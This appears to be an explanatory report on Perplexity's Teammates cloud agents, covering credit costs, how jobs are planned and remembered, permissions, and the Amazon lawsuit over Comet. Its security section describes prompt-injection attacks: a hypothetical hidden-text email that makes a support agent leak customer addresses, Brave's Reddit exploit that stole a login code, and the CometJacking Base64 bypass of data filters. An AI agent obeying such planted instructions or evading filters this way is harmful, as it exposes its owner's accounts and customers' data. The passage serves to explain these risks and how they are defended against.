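A Teammate alerts its owner when it needs a decision, and an owner away from a desk will usually see the alert first on a phone. A new app therefore affects how quickly the owner can respond, but it does not make the Teammate more capable, because the work happens in the cloud whichever app the owner uses.

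IT之家 also said that the abilities it listed came from Perplexity's description and that it had no independent test results. It had no details of usage limits or the macOS version the app requires.

### What the subscription buys

Paying annually for Max works out at about $167 a month and saves $400 over the year, but Perplexity offers annual billing only on the web. Begeek saw the price as the main obstacle for most people and thought Perplexity was aiming at those who could make the subscription pay for itself.

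An annual subscription is a long commitment to a research preview. In most countries, Perplexity gives annual subscribers 48 hours to request a refund and monthly subscribers 24 hours. Customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Turkey get 14 days, and those in South Korea and Brazil get seven. Even 14 days is a short time to judge an agent marketed for looking after projects over months.

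Perplexity made Teammates free for Max subscribers during a promotional period, after which Teammates use the plan's credits. Kanchwala does not say how long the period lasts. Sugue reported that credit use rises when several agents run in parallel, when they process large files or codebases, and when automations run often.

Max includes 10,000 credits a month. Perplexity's help page on credits gave that figure in September, and TechNews reported the same number at the launch, according to AiSeek. Extra credits cost 1 cent each, so the monthly allowance would cost $100 if bought separately. The $200 Max subscription also covers other things, such as the highest level of access to Perplexity's models. A Pro subscriber could get the same 10,000 credits for $120 in total, but without Teammates.

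New Max subscribers also get 35,000 bonus credits, which expire after 30 days. The bonus and the promotional period make the first month a poor guide to later ones. A new subscriber's allowance falls from 45,000 credits in the first month to 10,000 in the second. Unused monthly credits do not carry over.

### A Teammate that runs every hour

A Teammate that checks something every hour, such as a competitor's prices or a channel for bug reports, runs 720 times in 30 days. If nothing else uses the plan's 10,000 credits, it can spend about 14 credits per run, worth about 14 cents.

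When Perplexity launched Teammates, it had not published a typical credit figure for a Teammate's run, but its help page on credits gives ranges for tasks in Computer. The page has two conflicting ranges for a light task. The summary at the top gives about 15 to 70 credits, while the table below it gives 100 to 350, with the example of summarizing an earnings call and picking out the risks. The next table applies each of these figures to the hourly Teammate, with extra credits at 1 cent each.

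| Credits per run | Credits in 30 days | How long 10,000 credits last | Extra cost beyond the $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10,800 | 28 days | $8 |
| 70 | 50,400 | 6 days | $404 |
| 100 | 72,000 | 4 days | $620 |
| 350 | 252,000 | 29 hours | $2,420 |

Only the lowest figure comes close to fitting the plan. Actual credit use may well be lower than the rest of the table suggests, because many runs would find nothing new, and checking a quiet channel takes less work than summarizing an earnings call. An owner can also reduce the number of runs. A Teammate that runs once a day has about 333 credits per run, enough for most light tasks even by the higher estimate. A new bug report can also start an automation, so the Teammate doesn't have to keep checking for one.

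Larger jobs use up the allowance much faster. Perplexity estimates that a report comparing competitors' prices and features uses 350 to 950 credits, and a branded pitch deck with market sizing and financials uses 875 to 2,275. The largest projects, such as building a dashboard and collecting its data, use 2,400 to 9,800, so one can use nearly a month's credits. Moore's broken website used 10,000 in two days, slightly more than the range Perplexity considers typical for a large project.

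Karo's *Perplexity Hub* (2026), a user's guide, warns that open-ended requests use credits fastest, and that "Research this market" can use more than 500. At 500 each, the plan covers 20 such requests a month. Karo recommends narrowing the request, for example to five bullet points and three sources. This is good advice for Computer but awkward for Teammates, which are meant to take broad goals. The owner might do better to put limits in the Teammate's standing instructions, such as a maximum length for each update and a rule to stop when nothing has changed.

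#### When the credits run out

When a Computer user runs out of credits, active tasks pause until the user has more. If the same rule applies to Teammates, a market report would arrive late, which is rarely serious, but a Teammate acting as on-call engineer would miss whatever breaks during the pause. Perplexity emails users when credits run low and again when they run out, so the owner has a chance to prevent this.

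Automatic credit purchases are off by default, but subscribers can turn them on. On Max, they start when the balance falls to 2,500 credits, and the user sets the size of each purchase and a monthly spending limit. An overall cap on credit purchases is $200 a month by default, and the user can raise it to as much as $5,000. Sacra described Perplexity's credit pricing as having no ceiling on what one user can spend. That is not quite right for Max, though few individuals would reach $5,000 a month.

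Under the default cap, a Max subscriber can use 30,000 credits a month, 10,000 from the plan and 20,000 bought. A Teammate that ran every hour and used 100 credits per run would reach that limit halfway through the thirteenth day. By then the owner would have spent $400, and the Teammate would stay paused for the rest of the month unless the owner raised the cap.

Refunds are also harder to apply to continuing work. Perplexity restores the credits when a Computer task fails because of an error on its side, but not when a task finishes with a disappointing result or the user stops it partway. A Teammate that has monitored the wrong thing for three weeks has not clearly failed or finished. Its owner can probably see the expense building up, because Perplexity breaks down credit use by thread and each Teammate has a single thread. However, the owner can't tell from a steady, modest expense whether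 the work is useful.

The price also affects how realistic Srinivas's prediction of hundreds of Teammates per person is. If each Teammate used 10,000 credits a month, a hundred would use a million, which is $10,000 a month per employee at the September price. Organizations might pay that for a few people whose time is very expensive. For hundreds of Teammates per person to become normal, running them would have to get much cheaper, or most of them would have to be idle most of the time.

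## How a Teammate carries out a job

Almost all public information about how a Teammate works comes from Perplexity's product page, documentation and release notes. These sources describe the order of steps in a job fairly well, but often don't explain how each step works.

### The role, the brief and the rules

Users set up a Teammate by assigning it a role, writing a standing brief and setting rules on when it must consult them, Kanchwala reported. Unlike a request to a chatbot, the brief still applies after the first result.

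Perplexity's release notes, republished by the tracking site Releasebot in *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), contain three sample briefs. In one, the Teammate checks the user's email and calendar every morning, drafts any necessary replies and prepares notes for the day's meetings. In another, it tracks two competitors for price changes, launches and new hires. In the third, it drafts a reply to every new support email, using the company's policies and order history.

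The sample briefs are each two or three sentences long, and they differ in how much they leave to the Teammate's judgment. The support brief ends with "Check with me before any refund", which is a clear rule because a refund is a definite event. The competitor brief's instruction to "Flag anything important right away" requires the Teammate to decide what is important. Anthropic warned that Duet can get this kind of judgment wrong, and Perplexity has published nothing on how often a Teammate does.

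Cross (2026), in *Perplexity Teammates Work Overnight, Costing $200 Monthly*, gives two more examples of rules. A Teammate can consult its owner when a proposed fix needs approval, or when it cannot isolate a problem within 15 minutes. The time limit is more interesting because it doesn't require the model to recognize that it is stuck. Moore's agent spent two days on a broken website without recognizing that it was stuck, and a 15-minute rule could have alerted Moore almost at once. That assumes the software around the model enforces the limit. If the limit is only an instruction to the model, the model could lose track of the time. Perplexity has not said which is the case.

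### Planning and splitting the work

According to Sugue, a Teammate breaks a broad goal into separate tasks, identifies which can run in parallel and starts sub-agents for them.

A VentureBeat example about Perplexity Computer shows the limit of running tasks in parallel. A user asks for a briefing on every company attending a dinner that evening, based on the web, Slack, email and documents in Notion. The research on each company is independent, so a dinner with 12 companies could occupy 12 sub-agents. But the briefing can't be completed until all the research is finished, so the slowest sub-agent determines when the user gets it.

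In July, Perplexity gave Computer users a way to request something similar. A user could tell Computer to open a session for each engineering ticket. Each session would investigate a solution and return a plan with any questions, while the original session coordinated them. The user specified how to divide the work, whereas a Teammate has to decide that itself.

Each sub-agent works on its own computer and completes its task before the Teammate collects the results. One likely reason is to keep sub-agents from overwriting each other's files or competing for the same browser. Separate computers also suit software optimization, because each version of the program gets a clean machine.

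The disadvantage of waiting until the end is that if one sub-agent discovers halfway through that the plan rests on a mistake, such as an outdated list of companies, the others may keep using the old list until they finish. Teammates can message one another, but the coverage includes nothing about messages between the sub-agents of a single Teammate.

Perplexity has also not said whether the owner sees the plan before work begins. Since May, Computer has drafted a structured plan before any long or credit-heavy task and waited for the user to approve it or narrow its scope. The same step would protect a Teammate's owner from an expensive misunderstanding, but a Teammate that found a fault overnight would have to wait for its owner to wake up. Perplexity could reasonably ask for approval of the first plan and skip it for routine runs.

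### Checking and human review

After the sub-agents finish, the Teammate collects and checks their results. Perplexity has not disclosed how it checks them or what happens to a result that fails. The model in charge most likely reads each result and compares it with the task it assigned.

How useful this check is depends on the work. If a sub-agent has changed a program, the Teammate can run the program to see whether it works, but it can't test a market report that way. Since July, Computer has had a feature called Check Sources, which compares the claims in an answer with the sources it cites. Perplexity presents it as something the user runs, and may not have built it into a Teammate's own check. Even if it has, the feature can only catch claims that the sources don't support, not an important fact that every sub-agent missed.

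Another weakness is that a Teammate and its sub-agents all use the same model by default. When that model checks the work, it may well miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Perplexity lets users assign different models to different tasks, so an owner could ask for a different model to do the checking. That would probably help, but nobody seems to have tested it on Teammates.

The Teammate then returns the work to its owner. Sugue lists reports, pull requests and configuration changes as typical results. Pull requests (proposed code changes) have a built-in human review step, but reports do not, so the owner has to decide how carefully to read each one.

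Review at the end also comes too late for some of a Teammate's actions, such as sending a Slack message that a colleague has already read. Since August, Computer has had an "Always ask" setting for actions in outside services. The user can approve a single action, allow that tool for the rest of the thread, or refuse. Recurring runs inherit any approval given for the thread. A thread in Computer usually covers one task, but a Teammate has only one thread for as long as it exists. If the setting works the same way for Teammates, a single click could authorize a type of action for months.

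### One thread and a growing memory

Each Teammate has a single thread in the sidebar of the Perplexity app, where the owner can follow its work. The thread holds the whole history of instructions, questions and results, so the owner doesn't have to explain the project again. However, it will eventually become too long for the model's context window.

Perplexity handles this in Computer with compaction, the summarizing of older history that Moore had praised. The November 6 release notes, which also introduced Teammates, describe a version that runs in the background of new long conversations. Perplexity says this version cut pauses for summarizing by 94% and credits used per turn by 7%. Teammates presumably use it too, since they run on Computer and have the longest threads.

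Summaries leave things out, and a thread that lasts for months will be summarized many times. If an owner mentions in the first week that one customer always pays late and should not get reminders, later summaries may omit this. Perplexity probably gives the model the full role and brief on every run, which would prevent them from being lost in the same way, but the company has not confirmed this. Lasting instructions are therefore probably safer in the brief than in an old message in the thread.

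Teammates also keep information in memory. A new Teammate starts with projects, skills and memory carried over from Computer. Cross reported that a Teammate remembers project goals, past tasks, shared documents and the user's feedback.

Perplexity says that Brain, Computer's memory system, builds a graph of how the user's sessions, connected apps, files and past decisions relate, and refreshes it overnight. According to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity releases Brain Memory System for Perplexity Computer*, Brain groups information by topic and retrieves it only when a task requires it, so the model has less text to read. Brain also writes wiki pages about the people, projects and preferences that matter to the user. Since late July, every Computer session has started with a catalog of these pages, and the model can choose which ones to use.

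When Brain launched in July, Perplexity reported that it raised the correctness of answers by 25% and recall by 16% on tasks with earlier context, and cut their cost by 13%. Adding the catalog later that month improved its scores on memory benchmarks by 10 percentage points. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own tests, and the release notes don't list the tasks used. The tests also only compare Computer's answers with and without memory. They don't measure whether the memory stays correct after six months of changing prices, staff and priorities, which matters just as much for a Teammate.

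Perplexity has not explained how Brain resolves a conflict between an old memory and a new one, or when it discards something. It is also unclear whether each Teammate has its own memory or all of a user's Teammates share one. Every memory in Brain links to the session or file it came from, so a user can trace a wrong memory to its source and delete the memory.

### Acting without a new request

Memory lets a Teammate continue where it stopped, and automations start it again. Perplexity released automations for Computer on October 5, a month before Teammates. Each automation can build on its earlier runs. In one of Perplexity's examples, a supplier's email about a delay prompts Computer to identify the affected orders and draft a recovery plan.

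Teammates also run on automations, and a user can tell one to monitor particular channels, repositories or workflows. Perplexity has not published the sequence, but when an event arrives, the software probably starts the model with the brief, a summary of the thread and the details of the event. The model would then decide whether the event matters. If it does, the Teammate would plan a response, and if not, it would stop until the next event.

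Some of the most valuable things for a Teammate to notice don't generate a message, such as a regular customer who stops ordering. A Teammate can find this only by checking the order history from time to time and comparing it with the customer's usual pattern. One of Perplexity's sample automations handles a simple version by following up when a priority customer has not replied in four days. In that case, the user has chosen the customer's status and the number of days in advance. A Teammate asked more broadly to look after sales would have to work out that a bakery that orders flour every week is overdue after ten days, while a hotel that orders twice a year is not.

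The main advance that Teammates promise over automations is that the user states the goal and the Teammate finds suitable responses, changing them when circumstances change. Sugue reported that a Teammate can keep monitoring a project after the work is complete and make updates based on what it finds. The coverage does not show whether it can rewrite its own automations. If it can't, it may keep running outdated checks, as an ordinary automation would.

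### Reaching other software

A user can connect a service without leaving the conversation. For instance, the user asks the Teammate to connect Gmail, approves the permissions it requests and tells it what to watch. In November, Perplexity also began packaging plugins with skills, so one installation adds both the connection to a service and the instructions for using it. Users can import compatible plugins from GitHub or upload their own. The packages follow an open standard, so people who build one for a Teammate can also use it with other companies' agents.

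For an app or website without a plugin, the Teammate uses its own desktop and browser. This lets it use much more software, including old internal systems that are unlikely to get a plugin. It is also slower, because each click requires another run of the model, and more fragile, because a redesigned page can confuse it. Monitoring is probably harder too, since a plugin can pass on an event when it happens, whereas a Teammate using a browser would have to keep checking the page for changes.

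Cross wrote that each Teammate runs in an isolated virtual machine in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the browser tab. Sugue also described a separate computer for each Teammate. Kanchwala and Punto Informatico instead described Perplexity Computer as a system that sends agents to work on the user's own device. That description fits Personal Computer, the version for Macs and Windows PCs, but not Teammates.

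The owner can open that computer and take control of it. This would be useful if a website required a code from the owner's phone, or if the Teammate kept choosing the wrong item in a menu. Perplexity has not explained what happens when the owner hands back control. The Teammate needs information about what the owner changed, which could come from a record of the owner's actions or just from the state of the screen. The screen would not show why the owner stepped in, so it would be safer for the owner to explain the correction in the thread too.

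Owners can redirect a Teammate by message while it is running, without taking over the desktop. In Computer, users can also hold messages until the agent finishes what it is doing, or ask a question in a separate side chat that cannot alter the main task. Perplexity has not said whether either feature works with Teammates.

### Working with other Teammates and with colleagues

Several Teammates can work in one project. They share its context, files and instructions, but each keeps its own role. People and agents edit the same files in the project's permanent file system, so one Teammate can use another's work without anyone uploading it again.

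Every project also has its own Brain, which updates once a day from the project's conversations and files. If a research Teammate learns that a competitor has cut its prices, a Teammate that manages advertising might not get this from Brain until the next day. Teammates can avoid this delay by messaging each other when new information arrives. A handover is therefore probably a message that points to files in the project, although the coverage does not describe one in detail.

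Separate roles should keep Teammates from duplicating each other's work, as long as the roles don't overlap. If they do, a Teammate that runs advertising might try to lower a price on the website while another that tracks profit margins tries to raise it. Perplexity has not said which would prevail, or whether they would have to ask their owner. An owner with two Teammates can settle this in the briefs, but with the hundreds per person that Srinivas predicted, such conflicts would become a serious management problem.

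People who don't use Perplexity mostly interact with a Teammate in Slack, where it can follow up with them and they can work with it in the channels it monitors. In February, Srinivas told Fortune (2026) that Perplexity's own staff already used Computer to debug code, analyze metrics and make marketing material, often directly from Slack.

A Teammate's chat is visible only to its owner unless the owner shares it, in which case others can read it but not write in it. A colleague in Slack may therefore not know what brief the Teammate is following, and could ask for something that contradicts the owner's written instructions, such as dropping one competitor from the weekly report. The coverage does not explain how a Teammate handles such a conflict, so an owner would be wise to state in the rules whose requests it may follow.

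### Which model does the work

New Teammates use Claude Opus 5.5 by default. Any agents a Teammate starts use the same model unless the user specifies otherwise. Users can choose a different model for the Teammate or tell it to use particular models for particular tasks.

Cross gave a different account five days after the launch, saying the underlying platform distributes work among up to 19 specialized models, with Claude Opus 4.6 for central reasoning. This is the February description of Computer, and it matches the division of labor in *Perplexity Unveils AI System Built to Run Entire Workflows*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's article on Computer's launch.

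Perplexity changed Computer's models repeatedly in the months between, as its release notes show.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Main or default model |
|---|---|---|
| February | Computer | Claude Opus 4.6 for core reasoning, other models by function |
| May | Computer | GPT-5.5 for coordinating the work |
| August | Computer | GPT-5.6 Terra for sub-agents, GPT-5.6 Luna for scheduled automations |
| September | Computer | Perplexity chooses according to the effort level the user sets |
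| November | Teammates | Claude Opus 5.5 for the Teammate and its sub-agents |

Sugue's account is the one that applies to Teammates, because it describes them specifically, names a current model and draws on Perplexity's documentation for the product. Opus 4.6 was several versions old by November. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a Teammate could still give research to one model and quick lookups to another, but only if its owner told it to.

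The default probably doesn't extend to every tool. A Teammate that runs an ad campaign may need pictures, and in May, Perplexity made OpenAI's GPT Image 2 the standard image generator in Computer. The Teammate would presumably use that model or a successor, while Claude does the planning and writing. It is also unclear which model handles a Teammate's scheduled checks. Perplexity had switched Computer's scheduled automations to Luna for efficiency, and using Opus 5.5 to check a quiet Slack channel every hour seems wasteful.

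Cross saw Perplexity's use of many models as its bet against rivals that rely on one. By default, though, a Teammate uses a single company's model throughout, the same one Anthropic uses in Duet. For an owner who keeps the default settings, any advantage a Teammate has must come from the software around the model, such as the sub-agents, the memory and the shared projects.

### A worked example: a fault in an online shop

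This example combines two of the jobs Perplexity proposes, on-call engineering and tracing a fault across several services. The shop and the fault are imaginary. The Teammate's abilities come from press accounts of Perplexity's material, except in steps marked as inferred.

1. The owner creates a Teammate, gives it the role of on-call engineer for an online shop and writes a brief to investigate every alert and propose a fix. The rules require it to get approval for any fix, and to contact the owner if it cannot isolate a problem within 15 minutes.

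2. In the chat, the owner asks it to connect Datadog, GitHub, Linear and Slack, approves the permissions and says which channels and repositories to watch.

3. At 2 a.m., Datadog reports that some customers cannot pay. The Teammate responds without a new request. Inferred: the software starts the model with the brief, a summary of the thread and the text of the alert.

4. The Teammate divides the investigation and starts sub-agents. Inferred: one reads the error records in Datadog, another goes through the latest code changes in GitHub, and a third searches Linear for earlier reports of the same fault. None of them needs the others' results, so they can work at once.

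5. Each sub-agent finishes on its own computer, and the Teammate collects and checks the results. Inferred: the errors began at 1:40 a.m. and affect only people paying with gift cards, and an engineer changed the gift-card code at 1:35. Only the two findings together point to the cause.

6. The Teammate has isolated the problem in time, so it doesn't have to call for help. It writes a fix and opens a pull request. Inferred: it first reproduces the fault on its own computer and confirms that the fix removes it.

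7. It alerts the owner that a fix needs approval and posts an update in Slack. Inferred: it also messages a customer-service Teammate in the same project, which can then mention the fault in its replies to complaints.

8. The owner reads the pull request and accepts it. The Teammate continues to monitor the shop. Inferred: it watches the error rate and reopens the investigation if payments keep failing.

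The investigation could be over by 2:15, but the shop keeps turning away gift-card customers until the owner wakes up. The owner could change the rules to let the Teammate undo a recent code change without asking, and require approval only for new code. That would get the shop working sooner, but the Teammate might one night remove a change the shop needed.

The rules also do little against a confident mistake. If a failure at the payment company had caused the errors, the Teammate might still have attributed them to the gift-card change, because it came five minutes before they began. Having concluded that it had isolated the problem, the Teammate would not apply the 15-minute rule, and its pull request would look as tidy as a correct one. The owner, half awake and reading on a phone, would be the only remaining check.

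## Permissions, security and legal disputes

Perplexity limits what a Teammate can reach, so safety depends less on how carefully its owner reads each request. The reported limits apply to its permissions, passwords, computer and chat. Each prevents some kinds of damage, but none stops a Teammate from misusing access its owner gave it.

### What each safeguard protects

Sugue reported that a Teammate inherits its permissions from the user's installed plugins and its project's settings. If the Gmail plugin can read messages but not send them, a Teammate can't send one through the plugin, even if the model makes a mistake or someone deceives it, because the limit does not depend on the model's judgment.

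A Teammate's permissions come from the plugin, not from its role. If someone connected Gmail to Computer in the spring with permission to send, a Teammate created in November to watch competitors' prices may also be able to send email. Security engineers try to give each program only the access its job requires. The launch coverage does not describe a way to do this for a single Teammate, so a cautious owner may have to remove plugins or rely on project settings.

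Perplexity encrypts saved credentials and enters them securely. Encryption protects against a thief who copies the stored data. Secure entry presumably means the software fills in the password without showing it to the model, as in Duet. Neither measure helps much once the Teammate has logged in. The website then recognizes the browser by its cookies and doesn't ask for the password again, so an attacker who can influence what the Teammate does in that browser doesn't need the password.

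Each Teammate also has an isolated computer with its own browser session and cookies. So a research Teammate that opens hundreds of unfamiliar websites doesn't have an advertising Teammate's logins. A malicious file it downloads should not reach the owner's laptop. But isolation does not limit what a Teammate can do in the owner's accounts. Teammates in the same project share files and message one another, so a false instruction one picks up from a website could reach another in an ordinary report.

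Other people can only read a shared chat, so a colleague cannot use it to redirect somebody else's Teammate. Sharing still exposes everything in the thread, which after several months might include passages from the owner's email. Colleagues can still work with the Teammate in Slack, and customers or outside contractors in a channel it monitors can probably influence it too.

### Prompt injection

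An outsider would most likely make a Teammate misuse its access through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. A language model receives its owner's brief, the thread's history and the email it has just opened as one run of text, so it has to distinguish the owner's instructions from material it should only read, and it sometimes makes mistakes. An ordinary email program can display the sentence "delete this inbox" without acting on it because it keeps commands separate from messages. Developers train models to ignore instructions in outside material, which makes attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out.

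Such an attack could work against Perplexity's sample brief for customer support, in which the Teammate drafts replies using the order history. An attacker could ask about a late parcel and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction to include the addresses of the last 20 customers in every reply. If the model follows the instruction, it will put the addresses in its draft. An owner who reads the draft will probably notice them. But if the owner has grown tired of approving routine replies and lets the Teammate send them itself, the addresses will go to the attacker.

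This theft requires an agent that can see private information, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent it, but a Teammate in customer service needs all three. An on-call engineering Teammate also has all three if it reads bug reports from the public, has access to private code and can post to outside services.

The lack of supervision makes this worse. People who ask Comet to summarize a web page are usually looking at the screen, and may notice if it suddenly opens their email. A Teammate can read messages at three in the morning, when nobody is watching. The attacker can also keep trying, since anyone can write to a public support address. If each email independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who sent 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

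A successful attack might also affect later sessions. If a false instruction got into Computer's memory, Computer could later treat it as something the owner had said, and the owner would delete it only after suspecting a problem.

### What researchers found in Comet

Within weeks of Comet's launch in July 2025, researchers showed that such attacks worked on it. In August, the browser maker Brave published one that used instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the agent followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

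Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25. Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. By mid-August the attack no longer seemed to work, so Brave published its account. Brave then tested further and found that Perplexity had still not fully solved the problem. Brave competes with Comet and had an interest in publicizing the flaw, but other agents have had similar problems. Developers can block one wording or hiding place fairly quickly, and attackers then look for another.

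PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes how two other reports became part of Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. One concerned CometJacking, an attack that took over the assistant to steal the user's data. It got past Perplexity's protections by encoding the data in Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The protections apparently looked for sensitive data only in its usual form. LayerX, the security firm that found the attack, said Perplexity had rejected its report as having no security impact.

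In the other report, Comet scanned an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious website and asked the user for bank credentials without any warning. The agent trusted a fraudulent email that needed no hidden instructions, so a filter that looks for hidden commands might have let it through. A Teammate that handles invoices would face the same danger from a convincing fake invoice.

Perplexity responded in court that it had addressed any such risks and that Amazon's expert had been unable to replicate them fully. Judge Smith, writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), considered Amazon's security evidence limited. Only one of the risks the expert described involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon's. But Smith was deciding whether Amazon faced enough harm to justify an emergency order, so the opinion does not establish that Comet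 was safe. A fix in Comet also would not necessarily protect a Teammate, which can access far more through its plugins.

#### Defenses for browser agents

In late 2025, Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a model that scans web pages for malicious instructions before the agent acts on them. It also released a set of examples for testing such detectors. BrowseSafe works separately from the agent's main model, so an attack has to get past both.

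In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defense got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A detector or other defense that does well on a fixed set of attacks may therefore do badly against someone trying to beat it. The tests did not cover Teammates, and Perplexity has not published how often such attacks succeed against them.

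Limits on access are more dependable because they still work after an attacker has deceived the model. An owner could have one Teammate read the web without access to private accounts and write reports for a second Teammate that has access. A report can still carry an attacker's instructions, but the second Teammate would read a few short reports instead of hundreds of unknown pages.

### Amazon's case against Comet

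Amazon objected to Comet mainly because it shopped in Amazon's store without permission and without identifying itself. By Smith's account, Amazon told Srinivas before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the store, and repeated this after the launch. The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown when an agent was active and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon once identified and blocked the agent.

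Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a lawyer's letter to Srinivas dated October 31, said that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" and must stop at once. Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, exactly a year before Perplexity launched Teammates. It accused Perplexity of disguising automated activity as human browsing and of putting customers' data at risk. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity had already rejected Amazon's claims and accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

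Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

#### The injunction and the appeal

On March 9, 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet's agent from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). Judge Maxine Chesney had said at the hearing that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The hours that Amazon's employees spent building tools to block Comet counted toward the $5,000 loss threshold. The appeals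 court soon suspended the order, so it had little practical effect.

On appeal, the companies disagreed about who was using Amazon's website. Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks the agent to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity therefore argued that the user was visiting Amazon and that its software helped the user as Apple's Safari does when it fills in an address at checkout.

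Amazon replied that Safari, unlike Perplexity's agent, does not decide what to click. Perplexity had said that the agent "behaves like an efficient human shopper." Amazon held Perplexity responsible for the agent's actions because Perplexity's servers directed it. Amazon cited Facebook's earlier court win against Power Ventures, which kept triggering messages on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

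Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed. The brief warns that Amazon's interpretation would discourage public-interest journalism and research. Journalists and researchers also use automated tools to collect information from websites whose owners might object.

The appeals court ruled for Perplexity on August 4, 2026. Smith wrote that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the agent is a tool "however advanced," so the user accessed Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but this did not count as entering Amazon's servers. Smith also noted that under Amazon's interpretation, customers might face criminal charges for helping Comet into their own accounts.

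The court limited the ruling to the evidence in front of it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, or whether Perplexity might in other circumstances control the agent closely enough to count as entering the website. It also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service.

#### After the ruling

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

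Amazon changed its approach on September 21, filing an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the August decision depended on the description of that process. As of early December, the press had reported no later step in the case, and no court appears to have ruled on the new complaint.

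An earlier case suggests that contract law could work better for Amazon. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn, in which the same appeals court found that collecting public data from a website was not unauthorized access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that hiQ later lost in the district court, which found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Perplexity's position differs because hiQ collected data for its own business, whereas Comet acts for a customer with an Amazon account.

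Amazon also began directly blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed." *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) presents the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the shopping.

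Amazon's complaints about Muse closely resembled those about Comet. It said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objected that agents skip the personalized parts of its pages. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

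The comparison is fair for an app that sells a restaurant's meals under its own name. It is less convincing for an agent that logs in to a customer's existing account and buys what the customer asked for, which is more like sending an assistant to the shop. Amazon has a good reason to want agents to identify themselves, since it has to tell them apart from fraudsters. It also earns money from advertising and recommendations that an agent can ignore, and it sells its own agents.

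### What the case means for Teammates

Comet won in August partly because it ran on the user's computer. A Teammate's browser runs on a cloud computer that Perplexity provides, so its requests to websites come from that computer and not from the owner's device. Ropes & Gray advised AI companies that a design is less likely to break the hacking law if the user's device contacts the website, and that a court might treat direct contact by the agent differently. The firm did not discuss Teammates, but their design seems to be the riskier kind.

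Perplexity could still argue that the court's reasoning, which treats an agent as a tool used by a person, applies wherever the tool runs. People have long rented cloud computers without making the provider responsible for everything they do there. But a Comet user asks for a particular product, while a Teammate may visit a website weeks after anyone last gave it an instruction. Amazon or another company could argue that only Perplexity was directing the Teammate at that moment. Personal Computer, which works through the user's own Mac, is closer to what the court considered.

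A website's own rules will affect most owners sooner than the hacking law will. A store's terms bind the customer who accepted them, so a Teammate's actions could put its owner in breach. The store might then close the owner's account, which would be a serious loss for a small business that buys or sells there. A website can also block the Teammate. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well.

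A block could also spoil a Teammate's work without causing a visible failure. If a Teammate compares prices at six stores and one blocks it, its report may cover only five stores or repeat an old price for the sixth. The owner should tell it to list every source it could not reach. A plugin is safer where one exists, because the service's operator normally has to permit the connection and can set terms for it.

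### Market orders

Srinivas has said that Teammates can monitor and manage market orders, where mistakes cost money almost immediately. A market order buys or sells at the best current price. It usually goes through quickly, but the investor does not know the exact price in advance. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, but the trade may not happen.

Monitoring an order and managing one carry very different risks. A Teammate that monitors orders only needs to read the brokerage account and alert the owner, while one that manages them would presumably have to place, change or cancel them. It is unclear from Srinivas's statement how much of this a Teammate may do by itself, which brokers it can work with, or whether Perplexity caps the size of a trade.

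It is also unclear whether each trade requires approval. The owner approves permissions when connecting a service and can write a rule requiring the Teammate to ask before trading. Computer's "Always ask" setting might also cover trades, unless the owner has allowed the trading tool for the whole thread. OpenAI is more explicit about shopping and requires a dot's owner to approve every purchase.

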